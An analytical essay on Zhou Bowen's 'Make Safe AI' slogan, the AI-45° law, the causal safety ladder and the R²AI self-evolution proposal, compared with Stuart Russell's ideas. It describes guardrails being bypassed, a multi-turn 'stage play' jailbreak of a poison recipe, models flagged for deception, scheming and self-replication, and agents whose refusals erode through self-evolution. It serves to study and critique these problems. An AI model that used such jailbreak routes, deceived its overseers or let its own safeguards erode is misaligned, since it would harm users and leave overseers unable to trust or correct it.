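# "Make AI Safe" and "Make Safe AI": Zhou Bowen's case for building safety into AI models

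## What the two phrases mean and where they came from

"Make AI Safe" and "Make Safe AI" are labels for two approaches to AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm. Zhou Bowen, the computer scientist who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses "Make AI Safe" for protections that developers add once a model exists, and "Make Safe AI" for safety that they design and train into a model from the start. He thinks the field depends far too heavily on protections added afterward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has drawn nearly the same contrast in nearly the same words.

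Suppose a company has finished training a chatbot and finds, shortly before release, that it will explain how to make a nerve agent. Under Make AI Safe, the company could add a filter, a second program that reads every question and answer and blocks the ones that look dangerous. The chatbot itself would be unchanged, so it would still give the recipe to anyone who words the request in a way the filter misses or who gets hold of the chatbot without the filter. Under Make Safe AI, the company would have trained the chatbot all along to consider whom an answer might hurt as part of working out the answer. There would be no separate part to bypass or remove, although somebody would still have to check that the training had worked.

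Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and later led AI research at the Chinese e-commerce company JD.com. He took over the Shanghai laboratory in July 2024, according to MERICS's *Profile*, a short study by a German institute that follows China. The laboratory is state-backed, and MERICS counts it among China's leaders in both building and governing advanced AI. Zhou criticises how developers handle safety, but he also favours developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything.

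### Post-training, red teaming and guardrails

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, described two rounds of it to a US Senate subcommittee, using the early ChatGPT as his example. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from many thousands of conversations between paid pairs of people, one playing the user and the other playing a polite and helpful machine. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, thousands of people ranked possible answers for qualities such as accuracy, politeness and avoidance of improper topics, and the system learned from the rankings a measure of quality that it could use to improve. Russell said that ChatGPT would be prone to racist remarks, advice on suicide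 and help with bioweapons without this second round, which reduced such answers, "although not to zero".

Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find weaknesses, which someone then has to repair. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes university students doing this at Zhou's laboratory, using algorithms that search for and rewrite trick questions. One question was about the geography of a nonexistent "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa. Models failed to spot the traps.

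"Guardrails" is a looser word that covers both filters outside a model and refusals that post-training has put into it. Neither kind is hard to defeat. Russell (2023) told a Senate forum that December, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, that it was "trivially easy" to remove trained refusals from open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. He also cited an exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology easily got detailed advice on creating new pathogens from models whose guardrails were meant to prevent it.

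Post-training is hard to place under either label because, unlike a filter, it changes the model itself, so one could fairly describe it as building safety in. Zhou nonetheless puts safety fine-tuning under Make AI Safe. Russell classified it similarly in his testimony, listing learning from human feedback among methods for improving safety "after the fact" and calling them "highly porous". He added that if they were nuclear power stations, they would leak continuously and explode frequently. Both men are presumably concerned with the order of events, in which the model first acquires its abilities, including dangerous ones, and safety training is then used to suppress them. But this leaves the boundary unclear, since a developer who moves the same safety training somewhat earlier could claim to have switched to Make Safe AI.

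### Zhou's speech of July 2024

Zhou made the complaint behind the slogan on 4 July 2024, in a speech to the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts each July. *以共商促共享 以善治促善智* (郜, 叶 and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Xinmin Evening News*, gives the fullest same-day account of the speech. Zhou began with the public's fears, which included leaked data, forged content, bias, lost jobs and the runaway machines of science fiction. He thought that most of these dangers were still potential, and that the root of the worry was that AI was developing out of balance.

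Zhou showed the audience a graph with AI capability, growing exponentially, on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis represented safety, with red teaming, safety labelling, guardrails and evaluation as typical techniques, and he described the work there as scattered, fragmented and after the fact. He called the resulting lopsided technology 跛脚 ("lame"). *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper Zhou wrote with three colleagues that December, uses a harsher English term, "crippled AI", and criticises existing safety work as reactive.

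Zhou attributed the imbalance to a difference in effort. Safety research, he said, was less systematic than capability research and had fewer talented people, a weaker commercial motive and far less computing power. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quotes him as saying that only 1 percent of investment goes to safety. He did not say there whose investment he meant or how it was counted, so the figure is better read as a rough order of magnitude than as a measurement. Other speakers at the conference favoured much larger shares. At a forum the next day, hosted and written up by Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing-based organisation working on AI safety, the computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin proposed devoting 10 percent of AI research and development to safety and security, and the legal scholar Ji Weidong supported devoting a third.

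In the speech, Zhou complains that safety gets too little investment and that it comes too late. These problems call for different remedies, because more money could buy much more red teaming and many more filters, but they would still be applied after a model is built. His "AI-45° law", announced in the same speech, holds that safety and capability should rise in equal measure over the long run. It mostly concerns the amount of safety, while the later slogan concerns the kind.

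Others shared both complaints that week. At Concordia AI's forum, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song stressed how easily deliberate attacks break existing alignment methods (techniques for making a model act as people intend) and called for systems that are safe by design, with provable guarantees. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also urged investment in safe-by-design approaches. A panel that included Shao Jing, who led work on large-model safety at Zhou's laboratory, agreed that existing alignment methods could not ensure that models were safe.

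### When the slogan appeared

The *Xinmin* account of the speech includes the whole argument about belated safety but not the pair of English phrases. Concordia AI's summary of Zhou's closing remarks at its forum on 5 July does not include the pair either. Press summaries leave things out, though, and he may have had the words on a slide. The December 2024 position paper is stronger evidence, because Zhou and his colleagues wrote it in English, at length, on this subject. The slogan does not appear in its body, which would be odd if it had already been the laboratory's motto.

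There is little record of the phrases until well into 2025. Zhou gave a report on the laboratory's safety work at a dialogue of scientists in Venice in September 2024, but Xinhua Silk Road's account of it does not mention them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a recap of that July's WAIC, covers his keynote and his announcement of SafeWork, the laboratory's family of safety projects, but does not mention the phrases either. On 1 August 2025, Xinhua Silk Road reported a similar phrase, "Building Inherently Safe AI". According to the same article, Zhou said in his 2024 speech that safety must be a core design principle and never an afterthought. That is closer to the slogan than anything in the *Xinmin* report, but the writer was looking back a year later and may have used some wording from Zhou's 2025 speech.

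The two phrases appear together in two undated texts. AI45Lab, a safety group within the laboratory, says it aims to move the industry from "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI". Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, attributes the pair to Zhou, calls it more recent than the AI-45° law, and reports that he named SafeWork as his main effort in that direction. Since he announced SafeWork in July 2025, the remark most likely dates from around then or later. So the argument was public in July 2024, but no dated source shows Zhou using the English pair before 2025.

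By then the contrast was already circulating under Russell's name. On 27 December 2023, six months before Zhou's speech, the British podcast London Futurists released an interview with him, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI* (2023). The hosts, David Wood and Calum Chace, worded the title, but it matches what Russell later said on stage. Zhou had chances to hear the phrase from him. Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) lists Russell among those at the Venice dialogue, and Concordia AI places the two men on the same panel at WAIC in 2025. The dates put Russell first, but no document traces Zhou's slogan to him. Yang and colleagues cite papers that Russell co-wrote, though not for this contrast, and more than one person could have thought of swapping the two words.

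### Russell's alternative: safety by construction

Russell drew the contrast most sharply in a talk dated 20 July 2024, a little over two weeks after Zhou's speech. In *AI*, Russell (2024) called talk of making AI safe a "conceptual trap", because it assumes that AI systems simply arrive and that the safety researcher's job starts there. He compared this to an alien spaceship landing on Earth and somebody having to make its contents, whatever they are, harmless to humanity, and said, "Good luck with that." He argued that AI should become more like aviation and nuclear power, where engineers can analyse the whole structure of what they build, and less like "avant-garde cookery theater".

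The talk largely repeated one he had given a month earlier. Its two main proposals, assistance games and "well-founded" AI, were older still and appear in the May 2023 slides *Safe AI* (Russell, 2023).

Assistance games are an answer to the question of which mathematical problem we could give a machine and be happy with the result, however well the machine solved it. A fixed objective does not work because any mistake in it becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable. For example, a powerful enough system told to stop climate change might remove the people who cause it. Russell thinks training a machine to imitate people also fails, because the machine may pick up human goals and pursue them for itself. His favourite example is the Bing chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife for it.

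In an assistance game, the machine's payoff is the same as the human's, but the machine does not know what that payoff is and has to learn about it from what the human does. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask. For example, a household robot considering whether to book its owner a holiday might put a 70 percent chance on the owner valuing the trip at +10 and a 30 percent chance on −10. Booking straight away is worth 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Proposing the trip first is worth 7, because the owner accepts in the good case and vetoes it in the bad one. In general, if u is the unknown value of an action and E is the average over what the machine thinks possible, asking is worth E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than E[u] or 0. If the machine is certain of u, it gains nothing by asking. The same calculation gives an uncertain machine a reason to let people switch it off.

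The arithmetic relies on an owner who knows what he wants and chooses accordingly. Real people often don't, and Russell counts human irrationality among the open problems, along with the differences between people's wishes. Preferences can also change, so a machine might manipulate them in order to satisfy them. Russell could point to an assistance-game system that helped players build things in the video game Minecraft, but he conceded that nobody could yet tell the public to replace ChatGPT with such a system.

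"Well-founded" AI is a proposal to build systems from parts that developers understand, combined in ways they understand, so that they can work out the properties of the whole from those of the parts. One candidate is probabilistic programming, in which a programmer explicitly writes out what a system assumes and how uncertain it is. A large neural network contains no such explicit statement, because its behaviour emerges from billions of adjustable numbers that no one wrote by hand.

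Russell's third proposal, the formal oracle, gets its safety from having a single job, which is to choose the next mathematically correct step in solving a problem or proving a theorem. Its output can only be a true consequence of what people put in, so it cannot lie or manipulate. He expects such systems to be fairly easy to prove safe and still worth a great deal of money. But an oracle cannot run errands or hold a conversation.

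He even said that developers who did this properly would not need to test their systems at all. That seems too strong even for his own examples, since aircraft makers test heavily however well they understand the design. His practical demands were more modest. He said "safe" is too vague a property to prove, so regulators should ask for proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. As a backup, he wanted two familiar safeguards, a detector for violations and an off switch.

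Russell and Zhou disagree about what to do with today's large models. Russell thinks they are the wrong technology, and he mocked the companies' choice by comparing them to an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers and then cannot get them certified, because the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the sea. Zhou keeps the large models, and in his 2024 speech he described the existing methods for fitting them to human preferences, which Russell calls porous, as the first stage of the laboratory's route to trustworthy AGI.

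Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a position closer to Russell's at the same WAIC. According to a release from the conference's organisers on Barchart (2024), he argued against patchwork safety that deals with each problem as it comes up. He wanted designers to build in mathematical principles that keep a machine's decisions centred on people, and to make machines that learn what people need by talking with them, which is close in outline to an assistance game. His proposal still included large models, but people would deal only with a provably safe "white box", never with the model directly. The white box appears to be a layer between the public and a model that may itself be unsafe, like a filter, except that the layer has been proved sound.

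## The AI-45° law and the ladder of safety methods

Zhou's AI-45° law adds a diagonal to the graph from his 2024 speech, which has capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. A developer who followed the diagonal would match every gain in capability with an equal gain in safety. Yang and colleagues, who described the law in a December 2024 paper, think actual development runs far below the diagonal.

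In the speech, as 郜 and colleagues reported it, Zhou accepted short-term swings around the 45° line but no long stay on either side. Staying below it for long means that systems become powerful faster than anyone learns to make them safe, while staying above it for long, he said, would hold back development and industrial use. In *R²AI*, a later position paper that Zhou co-wrote, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) write slightly more mildly that being above the line "may unnecessarily stall innovation".

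The upper limit is the odder half of the rule. A model that is safer than it is clever harms nobody, so the objection must be to the drawbacks of extra safety, such as using computing power that could have gone elsewhere or making a chatbot refuse harmless questions. Yang and colleagues do complain that guardrails often make systems less flexible and less usable. But the graph doesn't show these drawbacks. If a laboratory found a way to make its models much safer with few drawbacks, they would be well above the line, and the laboratory would have no reason to avoid this. In the same speech, Zhou also called for an approach that puts safety first, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling on safety.

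### Yellow and red lines

Below the diagonal, Yang and colleagues draw two more lines. The red line marks off the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low, and represents irreversible and catastrophic outcomes. They base it on five things that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, said AI systems must not do: copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and deceive. The yellow line is closer to the diagonal and is an early warning. A model would need only basic testing until it crossed the yellow line, and much stricter checks after that.

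The laboratory applied these lines in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), a report on seven kinds of risk. It sorts models into a green zone for routine deployment, a yellow zone for controlled deployment with stronger protections, and a red zone where development or deployment should stop. No model tested was in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or for deception and scheming. No model had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. These results apply only to models from mid-2025.

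That report gives a model a separate colour for each risk, so it can be green for cyberattacks and yellow for persuasion. The 45° graph would show the model as a single point. A model could therefore be on the diagonal, with a good average safety score, and still be over a red line because of one dangerous ability. The zones are more useful for deciding whether to release a model, and they would work just as well without the diagonal.

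### Putting real models on the graph

The graph in the December 2024 paper is a sketch with no numbers on its axes. Sun and colleagues plotted real models, using capability and safety scores from AIBench, a public leaderboard. They report that leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, score significantly higher on capability than on safety, so all of these fall below the line. In *Position*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) marked both axes from 0.5 to 0.9 for a talk at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and again credited AIBench.

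AIBench has close ties to the AI-45° law. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) lists its full title as "AIBench: Towards trustworthy evaluation under the 45° law". Two of AIBench's authors, Zicheng Zhang and Guangtao Zhai, give the Shanghai laboratory as their affiliation in *Large multimodal models evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI tests. So researchers at one laboratory proposed the law, helped to build the benchmark and plotted the results. This overlap does not make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to want scores from researchers elsewhere.

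The larger problem is that the two axes have no common unit. A capability score of 0.8 might mean that a model answered 80 percent of a set of exam questions correctly, and a safety score of 0.7 that it dealt properly with 70 percent of a set of dangerous requests. The gap of 0.1 depends on how hard each set is. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford studied more than 440 AI benchmarks (standard tests). About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness but didn't clearly define them. Only 16 percent used statistical methods to compare models, so a model slightly below the diagonal may be there by chance.

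Where a model falls relative to the 45° line depends heavily on the choice of test, as the laboratory's own model shows. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) plots the safety and capability of successive versions saved during training, and concludes that because both rose together, the model achieved the AI-45° law. The model scored 70.9 percent on MMMU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with images. On MM-SafetyBench, a safety test, it scored 92.0 percent, 21 points above the line. On FLAMES, which tests whether a model's answers fit human values and which the laboratory also counts as a safety test, it scored 65.3 percent, almost 6 points below the line.

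The two qualities also rose at different rates. Compared with the laboratory's starting model, scores improved by an average of 46.54 percent on safety tests and 13.45 percent on general ones. If those percentages were distances along the axes, the path would climb at about 74° rather than 45°, though a steeper path may be just what a model with a safety deficit needs.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer's first model scores 0.6 on capability and 0.4 on safety, and its successor scores 0.8 and 0.6. Both scores rise by 0.2, so the path between the two models climbs at 45°. Yet the second model is as far below the diagonal as the first, and a developer who kept improving both scores at equal rates would never reach it. For the second model to reach the diagonal with a capability score of 0.8, safety would have had to rise by 0.4, a climb of about 63°.

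"Follow the 45° line" can thus mean either that safety and capability should grow equally fast (ΔS = ΔC) or that they should be equally high (S = C). Yang and colleagues define the law by the rate of improvement, but Sun and colleagues judge real models by their position relative to the line.

Suppose the developer switches to an easier safety test, on which the same two models score 0.7 and 0.9. The path still climbs at 45°, but both models are above the line, where the worry is supposed to be too much safety. On a third test they score 0.55 and 0.60, so the path climbs at only 14° and the second model is far below the line, even though neither model has changed.

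Even with perfect tests, 45° would have no obvious advantage over other angles. Expected harm depends on how often a model fails and how bad each failure is, and failures become worse as models become more capable. If each failure of the second model did ten times as much damage, its failure rate would have to fall from the first model's 0.6 to 0.06 to keep expected harm the same, which requires a safety score of 0.94. On the 45° path, the second model's safety score would be 0.6 and its failure rate 0.4, so expected harm would rise nearly sevenfold.

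Another problem is that a benchmark score cannot go above 1, while Zhou's original graph showed capability growing exponentially. Once models get nearly everything right on a capability test, their scores stop rising even if their abilities keep growing. Safety scores can then catch up without any real change in the balance between safety and capability.

### A law in name

The graph can still serve as a warning, whatever the exact angle, if a developer runs the same tests on each new model and capability keeps rising while safety stays flat. It can also support an argument about budgets, which is largely how Zhou used it in 2024. But a developer cannot use it to determine how much safety is enough or whether a particular model is fit to release.

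The AI-45° law is a policy rather than a scientific law. A scientific law describes what happens, and a single clear exception counts against it. The laboratory says the leading models all break the AI-45° law, and it treats this as a criticism of the models. Yang and colleagues call the law a "guiding principle", say what "should ideally" happen, and add that strict adherence is not mandatory. In a passage of its July 2025 risk report quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2025), the laboratory bases its "development philosophy" on the law. The policy amounts to not letting safety fall far behind capability, which is sensible enough, but nobody has supplied the precision that the 45° suggests.

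Logogram suggests in a footnote that Zhou's graph may have drawn on an influential blog post by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The post came out shortly before his 2024 speech and had a similar graph, with dangerous capabilities on the horizontal axis and protective measures on the vertical. Apart from this similarity, the timing is the only evidence Logogram offers. METR's axes are narrower than Zhou's and arguably better chosen. One can ask whether particular protections are adequate for a model that can help make a pathogen, but it is much less clear what it would mean for safety in general to equal capability in general.

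### The causal ladder

The law gives a direction but no method. Yang and colleagues offer a method, the "causal ladder", which sorts safety techniques into three layers. They borrow the idea from Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner who divided questions about cause and effect into three levels.

A medical example illustrates Pearl's levels. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a certain drug died more often than patients who did not. This is an association, written P(death | drug), and it may only mean that doctors gave the drug to the sickest people. Intervention concerns what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone, written P(death | do(drug)), which a randomised trial can estimate. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. Even a randomised trial generally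 cannot settle that for one person.

Yang and colleagues match their layers to these levels as follows.

| Layer | Pearl's level | Question the AI should be able to answer | Some of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Association | What is it? | Supervised fine-tuning, machine unlearning |
| Intervenable | Intervention | What will happen if something is changed? | Learning from human or AI feedback, scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability, adversarial training |
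| Reflectable | Counterfactuals | What would have happened after a different choice? | Value reflection, world models, counterfactual interpretability |

In the bottom layer, a model learns human values as patterns in data. Fine-tuning trains it on good examples, and machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of bad ones, such as private information.

The middle layer is for checking and correcting a model. Yang and colleagues want people to be able to trace each step of its reasoning and change it in real time. Mechanistic interpretability would help by altering parts of a neural network to find out what they do. Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose output is too difficult or too large for people to check unaided.

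On the top rung, the model would examine its own conduct. It would weigh which values matter in a situation (value reflection) and use an internal model of the world to work out the consequences of an action before taking it. In July 2024 Zhou thought the field was mostly on the first rung, with some attempts at the second.

The paper's second scale has five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. The higher the level, the more a system has to rely on the reflectable layer. Trustworthy perception doesn't need that layer at all, while trustworthy reasoning needs it a little. Yang and colleagues combine the two scales in a grid and classify existing models on it, placing a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at the reasoning level. A high place on the grid doesn't mean that a model has passed a test.

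Logogram finds parts of the ladder familiar and promising. Value reflection resembles Constitutional AI, in which a model consults a written list of principles, and Russell's idea of machines that stay unsure what people want. But Logogram questions where several methods are placed. Machine unlearning is on the bottom rung and learning from human feedback is on the middle one, although both often amount to training a model to stop behaving badly. Counterfactual interpretability is presented as a more advanced form of mechanistic interpretability, but the term usually refers to a family of techniques from older kinds of machine learning.

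The laboratory's own papers support the complaint about human feedback. In his July 2024 speech, Zhou put such methods in the first stage. By December, learning from human feedback had moved up to the second layer, and in September 2025 Sun and colleagues listed it in the lowest of their five levels of "Make Safe AI". The technique had hardly changed. Pearl's levels have a mathematical reason for their order, since one cannot in general answer a higher-level question with lower-level data, however much there is. The safety ladder has no comparable result to justify its order, which may be why methods move between its levels so easily.

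Logogram also criticizes the ladder more broadly for naming areas of research without giving a detailed plan for making AGI safe. Scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability are closer to research goals than to finished tools, and it is unclear how any of the methods would work on a system as capable as a person. The comments under the essay include no reply from Zhou or his co-authors. They could fairly answer that position papers are meant to point to areas of research, though a reader could reasonably expect more detail from a paper subtitled "A Roadmap to Trustworthy AGI".

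### Zhou's mountain

Zhou used a different image in a July 2026 interview at WAIC, reported by 范佳来 and 江海啸 (2026) for the Chinese news outlet The Paper. He said that people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but that he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain. With each step up, climbers have to make sure their footing is safe. They should not ignore danger to reach the summit, or stand still for the sake of safety.

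The last part repeats the earlier concern about spending too long above the line. The rest is stricter than the graph, because Zhou's law allows short periods below the diagonal if the long-run balance is right, while a climber may not survive a single step on bad ground.

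## How safety is supposed to grow with capability

The R²AI paper of September 2025 is the fullest account of how a developer could make each increase in capability safe, as Zhou proposes. The name stands for "Resistant and Resilient AI". Resistance means withstanding known threats, and resilience means coping with unforeseen ones. Sun and colleagues presented the paper again at ICML in 2026, under a new title and with almost the same abstract. The 2025 version argues for a design but reports no experiments on it.

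In their ICML slides, Sun and colleagues add that Make AI Safe makes repairs offline, whereas safety under Make Safe AI keeps adapting while the model is in use. The slides also claim, without giving measurements, that Make Safe AI has a lower cost of defence and is resilient at every level of risk, and that Make AI Safe fails when the risks are irreversible. The claim about cost is surprising, since R²AI needs two safety models, an automated attacker, a verifier and continual retraining.

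They also object that existing versions of Make Safe AI struggle with unforeseen risks in open-ended settings. One version they criticize is "guaranteed safe" AI, which Russell and Bengio proposed with others. Developers would write down a safety requirement and a mathematical model of the world, then prove that the system meets the requirement. Another is Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. The objection to formal guarantees is fair, because a proof covers only what somebody put into the model of the world. The objection to Scientist AI is weaker, because a system without goals has no reason to invent harmful schemes, although people could still use its predictions in ways that nobody planned for.

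The paper cites two works co-written by Russell: the guaranteed-safe proposal and a consensus statement from Singapore on research priorities. It cites nothing of his on the contrast between making AI safe and making safe AI.

### Five levels of "Make Safe AI"

Sun and colleagues divide Make Safe AI into five levels based on the causal ladder. Alignment, the lowest level, corresponds to the bottom layer and includes learning from human feedback. Intervention corresponds to the middle layer. They split the top layer into three levels of reflection: mimetic, evolutionary and verifiable.

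Later papers from the laboratory describe methods that fit the upper four levels reasonably well. For intervention, *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes moving hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks into separate sections of a network and deleting those sections from the public version.

In mimetic reflection, a model imitates someone else's reasoning about safety. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an expert model critique another model's answer, then trains that model to reproduce the critique and its verdict. In evolutionary reflection, a model learns by trial and error. A second method in the same paper rewards a model for answering harmful requests safely, but rewards it on harmless requests only if its answer is both safe and fully helpful, so a model that refuses everything would get no reward on harmless requests.

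Verifiable reflection adds an outside check on the reasoning. In *Safin-1.5*, a model translates a problem into formal logic, and a separate program then searches for a proof. A proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises as translated, but not that the premises are true or that the translation captured everything that mattered.

### One attack through the system

The paper proposes "safe-by-coevolution" to deal with unforeseen risks. A model's safety is supposed to develop through a constant contest with an attacker, much as an immune system develops through exposure to infections. R²AI has four parts: a fast safe model, a slow safe model, a "safety wind tunnel" for simulated attacks, and the external environment where people use the system.

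Suppose someone tries a new trick, asking for help with a stage play in which a chemist explains, piece by piece over ten messages, how to make a poison. The fast model, a quick filter made of fixed rules and small detectors for particular threats, checks each message first. It has no rule about plays. If its result is uncertain, it passes the decision to the slow model, the large model that writes the answers and is meant to assess their consequences as it writes. The slow model may detect where the play is heading and stop. If it doesn't, the fast model checks the answer one last time and may well pass a harmless-looking fragment of dialogue.

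The attack has then succeeded, and the system can learn from it only if a monitor flags the conversation or a user reports it. In the wind tunnel, an AI attacker trained on such cases produces variations, perhaps with a novel instead of a play or explosives instead of poison. It can aim them at the fast model, the slow model or both. A verifier, which might be a set of rules, a trained classifier or a formal checker, decides whether each response breaks the safety limits. The fast model gets a quick patch against this trick. The slow model changes more gradually, through reinforcement learning on many such cases, and should learn to recognise what they have in common.

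The paper treats the two models as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses a strategy and a follower responds. The slow model leads, learning a long-term policy on the assumption that the fast model will always give its best response. The fast model treats the slow model as fixed and responds to the immediate threat.

Quick patches can create new risks. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) reports that new guardrail tools can contain hidden vulnerabilities even when the process that produces them optimises for safety. The wind tunnel therefore has to attack each repair as well as the original weakness. In Zhou's proposal, the tunnel does recheck old vulnerabilities as the system changes.

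### The argument by induction

The paper also gives a formal argument that this process could keep a system safe indefinitely. Let A_t be the system at step t of its development, and let M be the "safety margin", the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers build one system that is verifiably safe, so A_t₀ ∈ M for some starting time t₀.
2. A mechanism C turns any safe system into a safe successor, so if A_t ∈ M, then A_{t+1} = C(A_t) ∈ M.
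3. By induction, A_t ∈ M for every t ≥ t₀.

The conclusion follows from the two assumptions, so the argument depends on whether they are true. To support the assumption that the system starts out safe, the paper relies on formal verification, human oversight and existing alignment techniques, and cites guaranteed safe AI. Elsewhere, the paper describes this kind of guarantee as inadequate. The two positions are consistent if a guarantee can hold for a while in a familiar setting, but nobody has yet produced one for a general-purpose language model.

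A mechanism that leaves the system unchanged would satisfy the assumption about updates, because capability does not appear in the formula. For safety to grow with capability, C has to return a successor that is both safe and more capable, and the paper does not show that one always exists. If none exists, a developer can keep the system safe only by not making it more capable.

The formula also keeps M fixed, although the paper describes attackers adapting and social norms shifting. A system that was safe in January could be unsafe in June, without any update, because somebody has found a new attack. If the margin changes from M_t to M_{t+1}, an update that keeps the system inside the old margin may leave it outside the new one. C would have to account for the change in advance, but the difficulty of anticipating new risks is the problem that safe-by-coevolution was meant to solve.

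Even with a fixed margin, the induction works only if every update preserves safety. If, for illustration, each update independently had a 0.99 probability of doing so, the chance that 100 in a row would all preserve safety would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require a probability of about 0.9995 per update, or roughly one failure in 2,000.

Real updates are unlikely to be independent. If failures have a common cause, such as a blind spot in the verifier, they will cluster. The chance of 100 updates without a failure is then higher than 37 percent, but a failure may recur across many updates without anyone noticing. If each update weakens safety slightly, failure becomes more likely over time and 37 percent is too optimistic.

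### What repeated updates do to safety

There is evidence that safety can decline gradually as AI systems improve themselves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied such systems in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, which came partly from Zhou's laboratory and was published in the same month as the R²AI paper. Every model they tested was less safe after training on tasks it had generated itself. When they reran this training on two models for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps, they found a cumulative decline. Another agent never changed its parameters and only kept notes on strategies from earlier programming tasks. After three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests had fallen from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. None of these systems had anything like a wind tunnel, so the results show what happens when nobody intervenes.

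*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from identifying the parts of a network responsible for refusals and penalising changes to them during self-training. Safety stayed above 95 percent, and capability rose as much as it did in unconstrained training, where safety collapsed. This is close to the mechanism the induction needs, but preserving a model's refusals does not help with dangers it never learned to recognise.

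The laboratory tested these ideas in ReSI, which Zhou co-wrote. In each round, automated attackers look for prompts that draw unsafe answers from the current model. An AI-guided search then tries several ways of training on those failures. The best resulting model replaces the current one only if it is safer on a set of test requests and no more than three percentage points worse than the original model at following instructions and at answering harmless questions.

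In one round on the model Qwen3.6-27B, Zheng and colleagues expanded a promising trial from 1,022 training examples to 4,092 and changed the mix of data. The success rate of attacks that hijack the model's written reasoning rose from 16 to 26 percent, and the score for following instructions was six points below the original model's. The gate rejected this version. A stage of reinforcement learning then cut the attacks' success rate to 4 percent and brought the instruction-following score back within the limit. After more of the same training, the attacks' success rate rose to 8 percent, so the researchers kept the earlier version.

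The researchers did not train against X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, but its average success rate across four models still fell from 86 to 31 percent. It succeeded 57 percent of the time against the best of four leading models from other companies. The reasoning-hijack attack also became much less successful, but that is weaker evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, they used some of its test questions to choose between versions.

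ReSI has a serious gap as support for the induction, though, because its gate compares each model with the previous one, while the induction requires every model to be within a safety margin. A model that fails against nearly a third of attacks of a known kind would be outside any reasonable margin, so ReSI shows unsafe models improving without showing that safe models stay safe.

The measurements are also fairly coarse. The usual safety check in the gate had 128 requests, and a model could handle all of them safely yet still fail on about 2 percent of similar requests. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, even though a 4 meant that the answer included explicitly prohibited content.

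ReSI did not test whether safety can keep up with growing capability either, because its rounds trained for safety alone. General abilities stayed about the same in three of the models, while the fourth, Ministral, fell from 71 to 66 percent on difficult science questions. The process ended after one to three accepted rounds, when no further candidate passed the gate. Stopping is the right response if no safe successor is available, but a company may find it hard to stop while its competitors are still improving their models.

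*Safin-1.5* argues that safety wears away because ordinary models store safety knowledge in the same parameters as everything else, so later updates overwrite it. Further training can also revive dangerous knowledge that developers had suppressed. When the team deleted the sections of the model holding such knowledge, the removal lasted through later training, whereas the knowledge came back almost completely after a standard unlearning method. But the developer keeps a full copy, including the dangerous sections, for authorised users and as the starting point for the next update. That copy still has to be guarded, even though the public model may be safer.

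### Resetting after a failure

The R²AI paper includes a "reset-and-recover" rule for updates that go wrong. If a system crosses a red line, its development stops, and trusted earlier versions help to diagnose the failure and rebuild a verifiably safe version. The induction then restarts from that version. The paper compares this to the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which disaster happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. Earlier versions of the system serve as additional layers.

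In the earlier example, 1 percent of updates fail. If developers catch and fully reverse nine out of ten of those failures, the chance of getting through 100 updates without a lasting failure rises from 37 to about 90 percent. The remaining risk comes from failures they miss or cannot fully reverse.

A problem may go unnoticed because the verifier is wrong. The paper acknowledges that a system could adapt away from safety, but says that its internal evaluators, though imperfect, will improve along with the rest of it. That helps only if the evaluators improve faster than the system becomes harder to judge. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists trustworthy evaluation by judges that are themselves changing as an open problem.

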